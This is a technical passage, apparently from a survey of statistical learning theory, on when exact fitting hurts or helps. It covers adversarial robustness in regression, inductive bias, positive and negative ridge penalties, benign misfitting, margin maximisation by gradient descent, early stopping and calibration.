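An exact fit can also increase error when every training label is correct, if someone deliberately alters the test inputs. Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues (2021) study this in linear regression with equal-variance Gaussian features in *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise*. After seeing the model, an attacker may move each test input by a distance of up to ε, but only perpendicular to the true weights, so the correct label stays the same. The robust risk is the expected squared error after the worst such move.

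Let a² be the squared error in the fitted weights along the direction of the true weights, and b² the squared error perpendicular to it. The ordinary excess risk is a² + b², and the robust risk is

a² + (1 + ε²)b² + √(8ε²b²(a² + b²)/π).

An attacker can exploit only the perpendicular part, so b² counts for more. A ridge penalty reduces b² but increases a². With true weights of length 1, two weights per example and ε = 0.4, the formulas give:

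| | Exact fit | Ridge, λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| a² | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| b² | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Ordinary excess risk | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Robust risk | 0.77 | 0.75 |

The ridge penalty makes ordinary predictions slightly worse but robust ones slightly better. With five weights per example, the exact fit has a robust risk of 1.05, compared with 1 for predicting zero everywhere. The best ridge penalty lowers it to 0.98. Donhauser and colleagues find the same effect in logistic regression and in small networks trained to distinguish the handwritten digits 1 and 3. In the networks, early stopping improved robust accuracy even after they had cleaned the data.

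These results compare a penalised model with one particular exact fit. *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression* (2026) points out that earlier theory did not rule out more robust exact fits, although some exact fits are already known to reach the best possible rate for ordinary risk.

With noisy labels in a fixed dimension and enough data, no exact fit stays accurate against an attacker who can move inputs a fixed distance in any direction. Almost every input then has a mislabelled training point within that distance, and every exact fit gives the wrong answer there. This is true even of fits whose errors are confined to narrow spikes around the mislabelled points, which are harmless on ordinary test inputs.

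### When a better-suited model suffers more from noise

A model whose structure closely matches the task usually learns from fewer examples, but that structure can be a disadvantage if the model must also fit wrong labels exactly. *Strong inductive biases provably prevent harmless interpolation* (Aerni, Milanta and colleagues, 2023) shows this with convolutional models, which apply small filters to local patches of the input. A small filter gives the model a strong inductive bias, meaning a strong preference for functions that depend only on local patterns.

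The theorem concerns kernel regression in which the filter size and the number of examples both grow with the input dimension, and the true function depends on a few neighbouring features. If the filter size grows more slowly than a certain rate, error falls strictly faster with the best ridge penalty than with an exact fit; above that rate, it falls equally fast with both. When filters are small, the training error of the best ridge model approaches the noise level, which means the model leaves the noise unfitted, but when they are large, even the best ridge model fits part of the noise.

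Aerni and colleagues then trained convolutional networks on 200 synthetic images containing either circles or crosses, each at most five pixels wide, and flipped 20% of the labels. With small filters, stopping training at the best moment gave clearly lower test error than continuing to an exact fit, and the stopped networks fitted none of the flipped labels. With large filters, stopping early had no advantage, and the best stopped networks had fitted all the flipped labels.

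When all the labels were correct, fitting them exactly did no harm at any filter size. The loss of accuracy therefore comes from combining a strong bias with noisy labels. The ℓ1 solution in the previous section had a similar weakness. A model that allows only a few kinds of function has fewer ways to fit a wrong label without harming its other predictions, so Aerni and colleagues advise against fitting noisy data exactly with strongly structured models, even highly overparameterised ones.

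## When the best explicit penalty is positive, zero or negative

Ridge regression with the best penalty strength is never worse than the minimum-norm exact fit, because that fit is its limit as the penalty approaches zero. It is strictly better only if the best strength differs from zero. With more weights than examples, the best penalty can be positive, zero or negative, although the conventional view is that a large model needs a clearly positive one. A negative penalty enlarges the weights instead of shrinking them.

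### When a positive penalty always helps

When there are fewer weights than examples and the labels are noisy, some positive penalty always gives a lower error than no penalty. *The Optimal Ridge Penalty for Real-world High-dimensional Data* (Kobak, Lomond and Sanchez, 2020) credits this result to Hoerl and Kennard's 1970 paper on ridge regression. Least squares is unbiased in this setting. A small penalty λ adds squared bias of order λ² but lowers the variance by an amount of order λ, so a small enough penalty reduces the error.

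The argument fails when there are more weights than examples. The exact fit then misses part of the true weights, so it already has bias, and a small penalty can change both the squared bias and the variance by amounts of order λ. The sign of the best penalty depends on which change is larger.

In two cases, the best penalty is still proven to be positive whenever the data are noisy. Hastie and colleagues proved this for features of equal variance, whatever the true weights. It also holds for any covariance if the true weights have no preferred alignment with the directions of high or low variance. Wu and Xu (2020), in *On the Optimal Weighted $\ell_2$ Regularization in Overparameterized Linear Regression*, credit this second result to Dobriban and Wager. In both cases the best penalty is again λ = dσ²/(nr²), where r² is the squared length of the true weights.

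When noise is low, the best penalty still gives a very close fit to the training data. With equal-variance features, two weights per example and r² = 5, the best penalty for σ² = 1 is 0.4, and the average squared training residual is 0.24. For σ² = 0.01, the best penalty is 0.004 and the average squared residual is 0.00004, or 0.4% of the noise variance. The best penalty is proportional to σ² and the residuals are roughly proportional to the penalty, so the average squared residual shrinks roughly as σ⁴.

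This holds for other methods too. If the true weights and the noise are Gaussian, tuned ridge has the lowest average error of any method. A method that ends at weights u instead of the ridge weights w increases the excess risk by ‖u − w‖² on average. For large n, the root-mean-square difference between its training predictions and those of ridge is at most (1 + √γ)‖u − w‖, where γ = d/n, so a method with much larger training residuals than ridge must have weights some distance from w. With σ² = 0.01, leaving an average squared residual equal to the noise variance raises the excess risk by at least 0.0015. Near-exact fitting is therefore necessary for the lowest possible error, but this minimum increase is tiny compared with the 2.5 that even the best method loses by missing half of the signal.

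### Subtracting the penalty that the data supply

A long tail of weak features adds a built-in penalty of S/n to the explicit penalty λ on the strong features, where S is the sum of the weak features' variances. If S/n already exceeds the best total penalty for the strong features, any positive λ makes the predictions worse, and a negative λ cancels part of the excess.

We can estimate the best λ from the formula for the strong features alone. Let b be the average squared true weight on a strong feature and c the average on a tail feature. The tail's signal, which has variance cS, acts as additional noise for the strong features. The best total penalty is then (σ² + cS)/(nb), and subtracting the built-in part gives

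best explicit penalty ≈ [σ² − (b − c)S] / (nb).

The sign depends on three quantities:

- If the weights are equally large everywhere (b = c), the best penalty is σ²/(nb), which is always positive and agrees with Dobriban and Wager's result.
- If the tail has the larger weights, the best penalty is positive even without noise.
- If the strong features have the larger weights, the best penalty is negative for σ² below (b − c)S, zero when the two are equal, and positive for more noise.

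*On the effect of noise on fitting linear regression models* (2024) derives the version for c = 0, where the tail features are irrelevant to the label.

In the earlier example with 100 examples, five strong features and 100,000 weak ones, S = 10, b = 1, c = 0 and σ² = 1. The built-in penalty is 0.1 and the best total is 0.01, so the formula gives λ = −0.09. If each tail feature also had a true weight of 1, the best λ would be +0.01.

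The formula omits the variance that the tail weights add to new predictions by storing noise. This variance grows roughly as the inverse square of the total penalty, from about 0.001 at λ = 0 to 0.14 at λ = −0.09. When it is included, the best penalty is about −0.06. The excess risk is about 0.14 at λ = 0.05, 0.09 for the exact fit, 0.06 at λ = −0.06 and 0.19 at λ = −0.09. The exact fit shrinks too much, so a negative penalty helps here, but one that is too negative gives a higher excess risk than the exact fit. The best penalty becomes positive once σ² exceeds about 8, rather than the 10 that the formula predicts.

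### When a negative penalty is well defined

With more weights than examples and a negative λ, the ridge objective has no minimum, because moving the weights in a direction perpendicular to every training input leaves the residuals unchanged and lowers the objective without bound. But as long as nλ is above minus the smallest eigenvalue of XXᵀ, the formula Xᵀ(XXᵀ + nλI)⁻¹y still gives the weights that minimise the objective among weighted sums of the training inputs. As nλ falls towards that limit, the weights generally grow without bound, and at the limit the inverse does not exist.

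In the example, the smallest eigenvalue is about 9.4, so λ must stay above −0.094. The formula does so badly because its value, −0.09, is almost at this limit.

Patil and colleagues use the exact limit on how negative the penalty can be when n and d are large. This limit can allow much stronger negative penalties than Wu and Xu's older bound, which depends only on the smallest feature variance. With four times as many features as examples, half with variance 1 and half with variance 0.01, the exact limit is about −0.19 and the older bound is −0.01.

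### Rats, simulations and digits

Kobak and colleagues started with a liver toxicity dataset that contains the activity of 3,116 genes and ten clinical measurements for each of 64 rats. They predicted each measurement by ridge regression and chose the penalty by ten-fold cross-validation. With 50 randomly chosen genes, the error had a clear minimum at a positive penalty, and much smaller penalties led to overfitting. With all 3,116 genes, five of the ten measurements had their lowest error at the smallest penalty tried. For four others, the best penalty was larger, but the error near the exact fit was almost as low.

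The experiment on these data included only positive penalties, so it is evidence that the best penalty can be close to zero, but not that it is negative. The cross-validation estimates are also noisy, because there were only 64 rats.

The evidence for negative penalties comes from a simulation, again with 64 examples. Each feature is the sum of a shared random quantity with variance 0.1 and its own independent noise with variance 1. All features have the same true weight, and the signal variance is ten times the noise variance. This resembles a latent-space model, in which a few hidden quantities determine the label and every feature is a noisy measurement of them. The shared quantity creates one strong direction, whose variance grows with the number of features, and the independent noise creates many weaker directions of equal variance.

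The best penalty was positive with 50, 75 or 150 features and turned negative at about 600. With 1,000 features it was −150 on the scale of Kobak and colleagues, who don't divide the squared error by n, or −2.3 on the scale used here. A penalty of about −15 would cancel the whole built-in penalty. The optimum is much closer to zero because the tail has only about 16 directions per training example, compared with 1,000 in the previous case, so the error from stored noise becomes large much sooner. By a rough calculation, the negative penalty lowers the excess risk by only a few percent.

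In their last experiment, they predicted the value of a handwritten digit, from 0 to 9, using 64 MNIST images and 2,000 random wave-like features. They drew 100 training sets. In the 80 where the smallest eigenvalue of XXᵀ was above 100, the average error was lowest at about λ = −1.25. In the other 20, the error diverged somewhere in the range of negative penalties they tried. Anyone using a negative penalty therefore needs to check the eigenvalues of the actual training set.

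### What the theorems add

The formula with b and c is an approximation for two groups of features. Wu and Xu prove a more general result in the limit where n and d grow in proportion. Raising λ always lowers the variance part of the error. If the average squared true weight increases with the feature variance, raising λ from zero also increases the squared bias, so the best penalty is negative when the noise is low enough. If the average squared true weight decreases with the feature variance, a positive penalty reduces the squared bias even without noise. They also prove that the best penalty is never negative when there are fewer weights than examples.

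Tsigler and Bartlett prove that the reduction in excess risk from a negative penalty can be arbitrarily large. Their sufficient conditions are low noise, little signal in the tail, and a sharp jump in effective rank where the strong directions end. The gain exceeds a constant factor only if the negative penalty cancels nearly all of the shrinkage caused by the tail, which requires a very long and even tail.

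Tsigler and Bartlett also work out a case with k equally strong directions and p equally weak ones. In their bounds, a suitable negative penalty cuts the signal lost in the strong directions by a factor of about pk/n², while the noise term stays at the order of k/n. That factor is 50 for the example with five strong features. If we lower the noise variance in that example from 1 to 0.01, the exact fit has an excess risk of about 0.048, and the best negative penalty reduces it to about 0.002.

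### A sign of the wrong penalty

Regularisation can still be useful when the best ridge penalty is zero or negative. Richards, Mourtada and Rosasco (2021) show in *Asymptotics of Ridge (less) Regression under General Source Condition* that an exact fit can beat every positive ridge penalty even when the labels are noisy. They did not study negative penalties. They attribute the result to a mismatch between the penalty and the problem. A ridge penalty is the right one if the true weights are equally large, on average, in every direction. When the signal is concentrated in the high-variance directions, the true weights in the low-variance directions are smaller than a ridge penalty assumes.

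The best method that is linear in the labels penalises each direction in inverse proportion to its expected squared weight, and the strength of that penalty is always positive. Wu and Xu reach the same conclusion for weighted ridge penalties. In the example, the true tail weights are all zero, so the ideal penalty on them is infinite, which amounts to deleting the tail. Ridge regression on the five remaining features, with λ = 0.01, has an excess risk of about 0.05, compared with 0.06 for the best negative penalty and 0.09 for the exact fit.

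However, this remedy requires knowing where the signal lies. Wu and Xu suggest setting the penalty weights with a simple function of the feature variances, chosen by cross-validation.

### When the test data differ from the training data

A change in the inputs between training and testing can reverse the sign of the best penalty. Suppose the training features have equal variance, there are two features per example, and r² = 5. The best penalty is positive on ordinary test data. Now suppose the test inputs vary only along the direction of the true weights. Only errors along that direction then matter, and the exact fit recovers half of the true weights' length there, so its excess risk is 5 × 0.5² = 1.25. A penalty of −0.1 raises the recovered share to 56% and lowers the excess risk to about 0.95.

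Patil and colleagues give general conditions for the sign of the best penalty. When the input distribution differs between training and test data, the best penalty can be negative even if the training features have equal variance, as they do here. If the test features have equal variance instead, it is positive even when the signal lies in the directions in which the training inputs vary most. If the true weights favour no particular direction, the best penalty stays positive under any such change in the inputs.

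A negative penalty can be best even with fewer weights than examples if the relation between inputs and labels changes between training and test. This can happen when the true weights are larger at test time and the noise is low, because a negative penalty enlarges the fitted weights and so moves them towards the true test-time weights.

### One example and 2,000 nuisance directions

In some problems, a good linear predictor has to overshoot its training labels. Ranade and Sahai (2026) show this in *The Fourth Quadrant* with a single training example. New inputs have one signal coordinate, with variance 100, and 2,000 nuisance coordinates, each with variance 1. The label is the signal coordinate divided by 10, with no noise. The training input has a signal coordinate of 10, so its label is 1, and its nuisance part has a squared length of 2,000.

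Gradient descent from zero weights can only reach multiples ηx of the training input x. For a new input with label y, the signal part contributes 100ηy to the prediction. The nuisance part contributes a random amount with variance 2,000η². The test error is therefore

(100η − 1)² + 2,000η².

At the training input, the signal part contributes 100η, but the nuisance part meets itself and contributes 2,000η. The prediction there is 2,100η. Four choices of η give these results:

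| Predictor | η | Share of the correct signal weight | Training prediction | Squared training error | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Exact fit | 1/2,100 | 5% | 1 | 0 | 0.91 |
| Best multiple | 1/120 | 83% | 17.5 | 272 | 0.17 |
| Correct signal weight | 1/100 | 100% | 21 | 400 | 0.20 |

Good prediction needs a signal weight close to the correct one, but any multiple of x that has one also has a large nuisance part. For the best multiple, this part mostly averages out at new inputs, where its standard deviation is only 0.37, but it adds 16.7 to the prediction at the training input. The exact fit avoids this overshoot only by shrinking the signal weight to a twentieth of its correct size.

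Ridge regression predicts 2,100/(2,100 + λ) at the training input, so the best multiple corresponds to λ = −1,980. The nuisance coordinates act as a built-in penalty of 2,000, which the negative λ reduces to 20. The solution is still well defined because λ is above −2,100. In general, for signal variance v, d nuisance directions and n examples, the best penalty is −(d/n)(1 − 1/v). It is negative if the signal coordinate varies more than a nuisance coordinate, zero if they vary equally and positive if the signal varies less.

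One step of stochastic gradient descent with step size 1/120 also gives the best multiple. Repeating the step on the same example would multiply the residual by −16.5 each time, so longer training with this step size would diverge.

Ranade and Sahai call the combination of a test error below that of the zero predictor and a training error above it "benign misfitting". Their formulas for more examples show where it ends:

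| Examples | Test error, exact fit | Test error, best combination | Squared training error, best combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 0.17 | 272 |
| 5 | 0.64 | 0.04 | 14.5 |
| 20 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.96 |
| 100 | 0.03 | 0.002 | 0.04 |

The same numbers arise from about 2,000 sensors that measure one hidden quantity, each with a noise variance about 20 times the variance of the quantity itself. Suppose we don't know how strongly each sensor responds and have only one set of readings, taken from a reference object whose value is 1. We can estimate a new object's value by multiplying each sensor's new reading by its reference reading and averaging the products. The noise in the new readings is independent of the noise in the reference readings, so the products of the two average out. If we apply the same rule to the reference readings, each noise term is squared and the estimate comes out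 near 21 instead of 1, but this error is harmless because we already know the reference value.

The calculation makes several simplifying assumptions. All training inputs have the same signal coordinate, and their nuisance parts are perpendicular and equally long. The training inputs are therefore fixed, while the test inputs are drawn at random from a different distribution. The nuisance variances are all equal, which makes every ridge solution a multiple of the exact fit. Ranade and Sahai report that the main effects persist in a companion model where the training and test inputs come from the same Gaussian distribution.

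The need to overshoot also depends on the signal direction being unknown. The predictor that uses only the signal coordinate has no training or test error, but it is not a combination of the training inputs and can't be identified from one example. Adding any component outside the span of the training inputs helps for some possible signal directions but hurts more for their mirror images. This argument covers only linear predictors, and Ranade and Sahai describe a non-linear way of combining the examples that avoids the large training error.

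## Classification: maximum margins, vanishing penalties and early stopping

With squared error, gradient descent stops once every residual is zero. Training data are separable if some weights classify every example correctly. The logistic loss has no such end point on separable data, because scaling up those weights always lowers the loss further. An example's signed score is its label (+1 or −1) times the model's score.

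An overparameterised linear model can usually separate its training data. Weights that fit labels of +1 and −1 exactly, as in regression, give every example a score equal to its label, so they separate the data however noisy the labels are.

During training the weights grow without limit, but the predicted categories depend only on their direction. The margin of a direction is the smallest signed score divided by the length of the weights. This margin is the distance from the boundary to the nearest training input. The shortest weights that give every example a signed score of at least 1 point in the direction with the largest margin.

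Suppose two training examples, at (1, 0) and (0, 2), both have label +1. Their signed scores are w₁ and 2w₂, so the shortest weights that make both scores at least 1 are (1, 0.5). These weights have length 1.118, which gives a margin of 1/1.118 = 0.894. The direction (1, 1) also classifies both examples correctly, but its margin is only 0.707. Under the weights (1, 0.5), both examples have a signed score of exactly 1, so both are support vectors, the training examples closest to the boundary. When every example is a support vector, as here, the maximum-margin weights are also the minimum-norm exact fit to the labels.

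### Selection by a vanishing penalty

A ridge penalty gives the logistic loss a finite minimum. Rosset, Zhu and Hastie, in *Margin Maximizing Loss Functions*, prove that the direction of this minimum tends to the maximum-margin direction as the penalty shrinks to zero. The argument is short:

1. As the penalty strength λ goes to zero, the smallest value of the penalised loss also goes to zero. The weights must therefore grow without limit.
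2. Compare two directions with margins a > b at the same length t. The penalty is the same for both. For large t, the total loss over n examples is at most about n·e^(−at) in the first direction and at least about e^(−bt) in the second.
3. The first direction has the lower loss once t exceeds log(n)/(a − b). For 1,000 examples and margins of 0.5 and 0.4, that happens at a length of about 69.
4. No direction with less than the largest margin can therefore be the limit.

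The proof needs a loss that falls fast enough for the example with the smallest signed score m to determine which classifier has the lower total loss. The logistic and exponential losses fall fast enough, but a loss that falls like 1/m does not. The norm in the penalty determines which margin is maximised, so an ℓ1 penalty leads to the largest margin relative to the ℓ1 norm.

### Selection by gradient descent

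Gradient descent on the logistic loss reaches the same direction with no penalty at all. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, prove this for every separable dataset, every starting point and every sufficiently small step size. In outline:

1. Each update adds a weighted sum of the training inputs multiplied by their labels. Once the signed scores are large, the weight on an example is close to e^(−m), where m is its signed score.
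2. An example with a signed score of 10 then counts about 150 times less than one with a signed score of 5. As the weights grow, only the examples with the smallest signed scores still matter.
3. The direction therefore tends to a combination of support vectors with non-negative coefficients.
4. That is the optimality condition for the shortest weights with all signed scores at least 1. The problem is convex, so only the maximum-margin solution satisfies it.

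The weights after t steps are ŵ log t plus a remainder, where ŵ is now the maximum-margin solution, scaled so that its smallest signed score is 1. The remainder stays bounded for almost every dataset. As in regression, the part of the starting weights perpendicular to the training inputs remains, but here it becomes negligible because the weights keep growing. For the same reason, multiplying one example's loss by a constant does not change the limiting direction.

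The two-point example can be solved exactly. If training starts from zero and takes very small steps, the weights at total training time t satisfy

w₁ + e^(w₁) = 1 + t and 2w₂ + e^(2w₂) = 1 + 4t.

For large t, this gives w₁ ≈ log t and w₂ ≈ 0.5 log t + 0.69. The table compares these weights with the ridge-penalised solutions for the same summed loss:

| | Weights | w₂/w₁ | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
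| Ridge, λ = 0.1 | (1.18, 1.06) | 0.90 | 0.742 |
| Ridge, λ = 0.001 | (4.67, 2.92) | 0.63 | 0.848 |
| Ridge, λ = 10⁻⁶ | (10.7, 6.01) | 0.56 | 0.873 |
| Descent, t = 10 | (2.18, 1.81) | 0.83 | 0.769 |
| Descent, t = 1,000 | (6.90, 4.15) | 0.60 | 0.857 |
| Descent, t = 10⁶ | (13.8, 7.60) | 0.55 | 0.876 |
| Descent, t = 10¹² | (27.6, 14.5) | 0.53 | 0.885 |
| Limit of both | infinite | 0.50 | 0.894 |

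Both routes are extremely slow. The training loss falls like 1/t, but the gap to the largest margin shrinks only like 1/log t, so predictions can change long after the loss has become tiny. For example, the score of a new input at (1, −1.8) changes from negative to positive when t is about 260,000, and by then the total loss is already 0.000005. *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026) lists faster variants that take larger steps as the gradient shrinks. These approach the limit at polynomial or geometric rates.

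The two paths share a limiting direction but do not always stay close. In their paper on logistic regression, Wu and colleagues prove that the distance between suitably matched points on the two paths tends to zero if the support vectors with positive coefficients span the training inputs, as they do here. They also construct two training examples for which this distance grows without limit.

### Networks whose output scales with a power of the weights

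Doubling all the weights of a three-layer ReLU network without biases multiplies its output by 2³. More generally, a network is homogeneous of order L if multiplying its weights by any positive c multiplies its output by c^L. The categories it predicts again depend only on the direction of the weights, and its normalised margin is the smallest signed score divided by the L-th power of the weights' length.

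Lyu and Li (2019) show in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* that, once the loss is low enough to guarantee that the network predicts every training label correctly, a smoothed version of the normalised margin never decreases. For the exponential loss, this smoothed margin is log(1/loss) divided by the L-th power of the weights' length. Their proof splits each movement of the weights into lengthening and turning and shows that any turning raises the smoothed margin. Since the margin has an upper limit, the turning must become slow relative to the lengthening. When the relative turning is slowest, the weights almost satisfy the first-order optimality conditions of the margin problem, and every limiting direction satisfies them exactly. The result for ReLU networks assumes infinitely small steps, while the result for ordinary gradient descent requires a smooth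 network.

In their experiments on handwritten digits, the normalised margin of a convolutional network was still rising after 10,000 passes through the data. It had reached about 0.00018 with a constant step size and about 0.0012 with steps that grew as the loss fell. *ImpMIA* (Golbari, Wasserman and colleagues, 2026) uses the optimality conditions to work out which examples a network was trained on, which is indirect evidence that real networks come close to meeting them.

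The first-order conditions guarantee the largest margin for a linear model, but for a network they guarantee only that no small change improves the margin to first order. Wei, Lee and colleagues (2018) prove a stronger result for penalised training in *Regularization Matters*, showing that the normalised margin of the global minimum tends to the largest that the architecture allows as the penalty vanishes. Their argument extends the one by Rosset and colleagues, but it does not establish whether training finds the global minimum.

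*On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks* (Vardi, Shamir and Srebro, 2021) gives an example of how far apart the two guarantees can be. The network has two hidden ReLU units, and the two training inputs are (1, 1/4) and (−1, 1/4), both with label +1. The first unit starts with a positive output weight and is active on both inputs, while the second is active on neither, so it receives no gradient and never changes. The first unit must then fit both inputs using their shared second coordinate, which is only 1/4. This requires weights with a squared length of 8 to reach signed scores of 1, whereas using one unit for each input requires only 3.88. Descent therefore ends with a normalised margin of 0.125, when 0.258 is possible, and its end point isn't even a local optimum.

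Choosing inputs that point in nearly opposite directions can make the gap arbitrarily large. However, if the first-layer weights have random directions and the output weights random signs, only about 0.6% of starts in this small network have the required pattern, and the share shrinks as the inputs become more nearly opposite. Vardi and colleagues also prove that fully connected linear networks of any depth reach the largest margin, and that two-layer ReLU networks without shared weights reach at least a local optimum if, in the limit, no hidden unit has an input of exactly zero on any training example.

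A guarantee for the network with the largest margin does not automatically apply to the network that training produces. Bounds on test error typically shrink as the margin grows, so a network with half the largest possible margin has a weaker guarantee. Adding weight decay would not solve the problem in the two-unit example, because the inactive unit would still get no gradient from the data and the penalty would only shrink its weights.

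Wei and colleagues give a classification problem with d input coordinates where the penalised global minimum needs a number of examples proportional to d, while the neural tangent kernel, whose features are fixed, needs a number proportional to d². For positive examples, the first coordinate is +1 or −1 and the second is zero. For negative examples, it is the other way round. The remaining coordinates are random signs. In a separate simulation with 200 examples and large starting weights, a small penalty increased both the margin and the test accuracy. The unpenalised network fitted every label within 50 steps but still did worse than the penalised one after 20,000. A penalty can therefore help within a realistic training time, but the simulation does not show where unpenalised training would eventually end.

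### The cost of the limit when labels are noisy

Rosset and colleagues left open whether maximum-margin classifiers predict well or whether a penalised model is likely to do better. Wu and colleagues answer this for one kind of noise. Their inputs are Gaussian, and the probability of each label is the logistic function of a linear score x·w*, so even the best classifier makes mistakes. The training data are still separable because there are at least as many features as examples.

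They distinguish three measures of performance on new data:

- The classification error is the probability of predicting the wrong label.
- The logistic risk is the expected logistic loss.
- The calibration error is the average squared difference between the predicted probability of a label and the true one.

A low excess logistic risk implies a low calibration error, which in turn implies a low excess classification error. The converse fails because the classification error does not depend on the length of the weights.

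The first result is that for every problem of this kind with finite signal variance, some stopping time makes the excess logistic risk go to zero as the number of examples grows. Gradient descent stopped at that time is therefore both calibrated and consistent. The proof stops at the first step where the training loss is no higher than that of the true weights, or of a truncated version of them. By then the training loss is low, but the norm of the weights is still fairly small.

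If training continues indefinitely, the weights converge in direction while their norm grows without bound. The predicted probabilities therefore tend to 0 or 1, and the calibration error stays above a positive constant. The loss on every new example that the limiting direction misclassifies grows in proportion to the norm, so the logistic risk becomes infinite.

Infinite risk could be due only to the length of the weights, so Wu and colleagues also compare classification errors. In problems where the signal involves only a few directions and the number of features d is about n log n, every linear classifier that fits all the labels needs exponentially many examples to reach a small excess error. Gradient descent stopped early needs polynomially many under mild conditions.

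A rough calculation explains the exponential. Rescaling the features to equal variance changes neither the classification errors nor which labels can be fitted. A constant share of the n labels contradicts the true score, so to fit them, the classifier must add a component to its weights that reverses the score on those examples. The squared length of this component, relative to that of the signal part, is at least about n/d, or 1/log n. The excess error grows with the square of the angle between the fitted and true weights, so it too is at least of order 1/log n. Halving this bound requires squaring the number of examples.

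Buna, Liu and Rebeschini (2026), in *Minimax Optimal Early-Stopped Gradient Descent for Gaussian Mixture Classification*, prove a lower bound of this order for exact fits to two Gaussian clusters with randomly flipped labels, without assuming that the signal is confined to a few directions. They also prove that stopped descent achieves the best rate possible for any classifier under several patterns of feature variances. If the i-th variance is proportional to i⁻², that rate is n^(−2/3). As n grows from a thousand to a million examples, the excess error of stopped descent then falls by a factor of about 100, while the lower bound for exact fits falls by a factor of two.

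Simulations at moderate sizes show the same pattern. Wu and colleagues used 1,000 examples and 2,000 features, with the i-th variance equal to i⁻². The first 100 true weights were 1 and the rest 0. Both the logistic risk and the classification error came close to their minimums at an intermediate stopping time, then rose as training approached an exact fit. Buna and colleagues found a similar fall and rise in classification error with 972 examples, 3,888 features and 10% of labels flipped.

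Boosting behaves similarly. *Boosting as a Regularized Path to a Maximum Margin Classifier* (Rosset, Zhu and Hastie, 2004) shows that its successive rounds approximately follow the path of ℓ1-penalised solutions as the penalty weakens, so stopping early acts like keeping a penalty. In Nikolaou's experiments with noisy labels, boosting that stopped early and scaled down each added tree had about a fifth of the excess risk of the original version without early stopping.

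Buna and colleagues stop training when the fitted weights are four times as long as the true ones. Like Wu and colleagues' stopping time, theirs depends on the true weights, which a learner doesn't know.

### When the maximum-margin classifier is harmless

The lower bound for exact fits is weak when the number of features d is far larger than n log n, because n/d is then tiny. The maximum-margin classifier can overfit benignly in this case, but only if the variances also follow a suitable pattern.

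In regression, the weighted least-squares problem that Shamir identified often leads the exact fit to the wrong predictor. For the maximum-margin classifier, he shows that the corresponding objective is a weighted squared hinge loss, which penalises a signed score only if it is below 1. Overfitting is benign if minimising this loss also minimises classification error, which is a much easier condition to meet than recovering the right numerical prediction.

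The earlier example with 100,000 weak features shows this. Suppose there is one strong feature, equal to the correct label (+1 or −1), and that 10 of the 100 training labels are flipped. The tail part of each input again has a squared length of about 10. If w is the weight on the strong feature, the correctly labelled examples fall short of a signed score of 1 by 1 − w, and the flipped ones by 1 + w. The maximum-margin solution therefore minimises

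w² + [90(1 − w)² + 10(1 + w)²]/10,

which gives w = 0.73. On new inputs, the tail adds a random amount with a standard deviation of only about 0.02, so the sign of the score is practically always correct. If new labels are also flipped with probability 0.1, the classification error is 10%, the lowest possible, even though the classifier has fitted ten wrong labels.

Tsigler, Chamon and colleagues (2025), in *Benign Overfitting and the Geometry of the Ridge Regression Solution*, study a more general model of clusters with opposite centres and flipped labels. They analyse ridge regression on the labels and its ridgeless limit, which is the maximum-margin classifier when all examples are support vectors. If the centres are far enough apart, the conditions for benign overfitting are the same as in regression. If they are too close together, the directions that only fit the training sample dominate,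 and the bounds no longer guarantee better-than-chance accuracy. Without label noise, increasing the ridge penalty does not substantially reduce classification error once the tail has a high effective rank.

### Different stopping times for errors and probabilities

A classifier can have the lowest possible error and still give very poor probabilities. In the example with ten flipped labels, the correct probability for the predicted label is 0.9, which corresponds to a score of log 9 = 2.2. Suppose we lengthen the maximum-margin weights until the training loss is one in a million per example. The scores on new inputs are then about ±10, and the model assigns its predictions a probability of 0.99996. The classification error is still 10%, but the logistic risk is 1.0. The best possible risk is 0.33, and always predicting a probability of one half gives 0.69.

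Soudry and colleagues trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 without a penalty. Between epochs 50 and 4,000, the validation loss rose from 0.52 to 1.18 while the validation error fell from 12.4% to 8.9%. They conclude that the rising loss doesn't mean the model is getting worse, and recommend using the validation error to decide when to stop training.

That is sound advice if only the predicted category matters, but when the probabilities matter, a rising loss can mean that they are getting worse. The experiment is also weak evidence that training long after an exact fit helps. Most of the improvement came before the network had fitted all the labels. Between epochs 2,000 and 4,000, when the training error was zero, the validation error fell only from 8.92% to 8.9%.

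In the example with flipped labels, the direction is already right, so dividing all the scores by a constant chosen on held-out data would correct the probabilities without changing any predicted category. In the problems where every exact fit has excess error, rescaling cannot correct the direction, but stopping early or keeping a penalty can improve both the direction and the probabilities.

Another option is to change the loss so that it no longer keeps falling as scores grow. Label smoothing, for example, might replace a target probability of 1 with 0.9, so that the loss on a single example is lowest at a score of 2.2. *The Implicit Bias of Logit Regularization* (2026) describes how such penalties on the outputs give signed scores finite targets instead of letting them grow without limit. Training then no longer drives the weights towards the maximum-margin limit.

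## How a network's parametrisation and optimiser decide which norm is small

Weight decay penalises the squared norm of a network's weights. Many settings of the weights usually compute the same function, so the effective penalty on a function is the smallest squared norm among the settings that compute it. This depends on how the network combines its weights.

### From a squared penalty to an ℓ1 penalty

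Suppose we write each coefficient of a linear model as w = u² − v² and train u and v instead of w. The model can still represent every linear function. For a given w, the sum u² + v² is at least |u² − v²| = |w|, and it equals |w| when u or v is zero. Weight decay on u and v is therefore an ℓ1 penalty on w.

In the earlier example with input (1, 2) and label 5, the exact fits satisfy w₁ + 2w₂ = 5. The fit (1, 2) has the smallest Euclidean norm, but its ℓ1 norm is 3. The fit (0, 2.5) has the smallest possible ℓ1 norm, 2.5, so a vanishing weight decay on u and v selects it. A larger penalty also keeps the first coefficient at exactly zero. Minimising the squared residual plus u₁² + v₁² + u₂² + v₂² gives w = (0, 2.375), which predicts 4.75. Ridge regression with the same strength keeps both weights nonzero and predicts 4.17.

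Deeper versions of this model, called diagonal linear networks, use w = u^D − v^D. The smallest u² + v² for a given w is then |w|^(2/D), which favours a few large coefficients even more strongly. For D above 2 this penalty isn't convex, and training can get stuck. With D = 3, for example, the best fit is still (0, 2.5), but there is also a local minimum near (5, 0).

### Small and large starting weights

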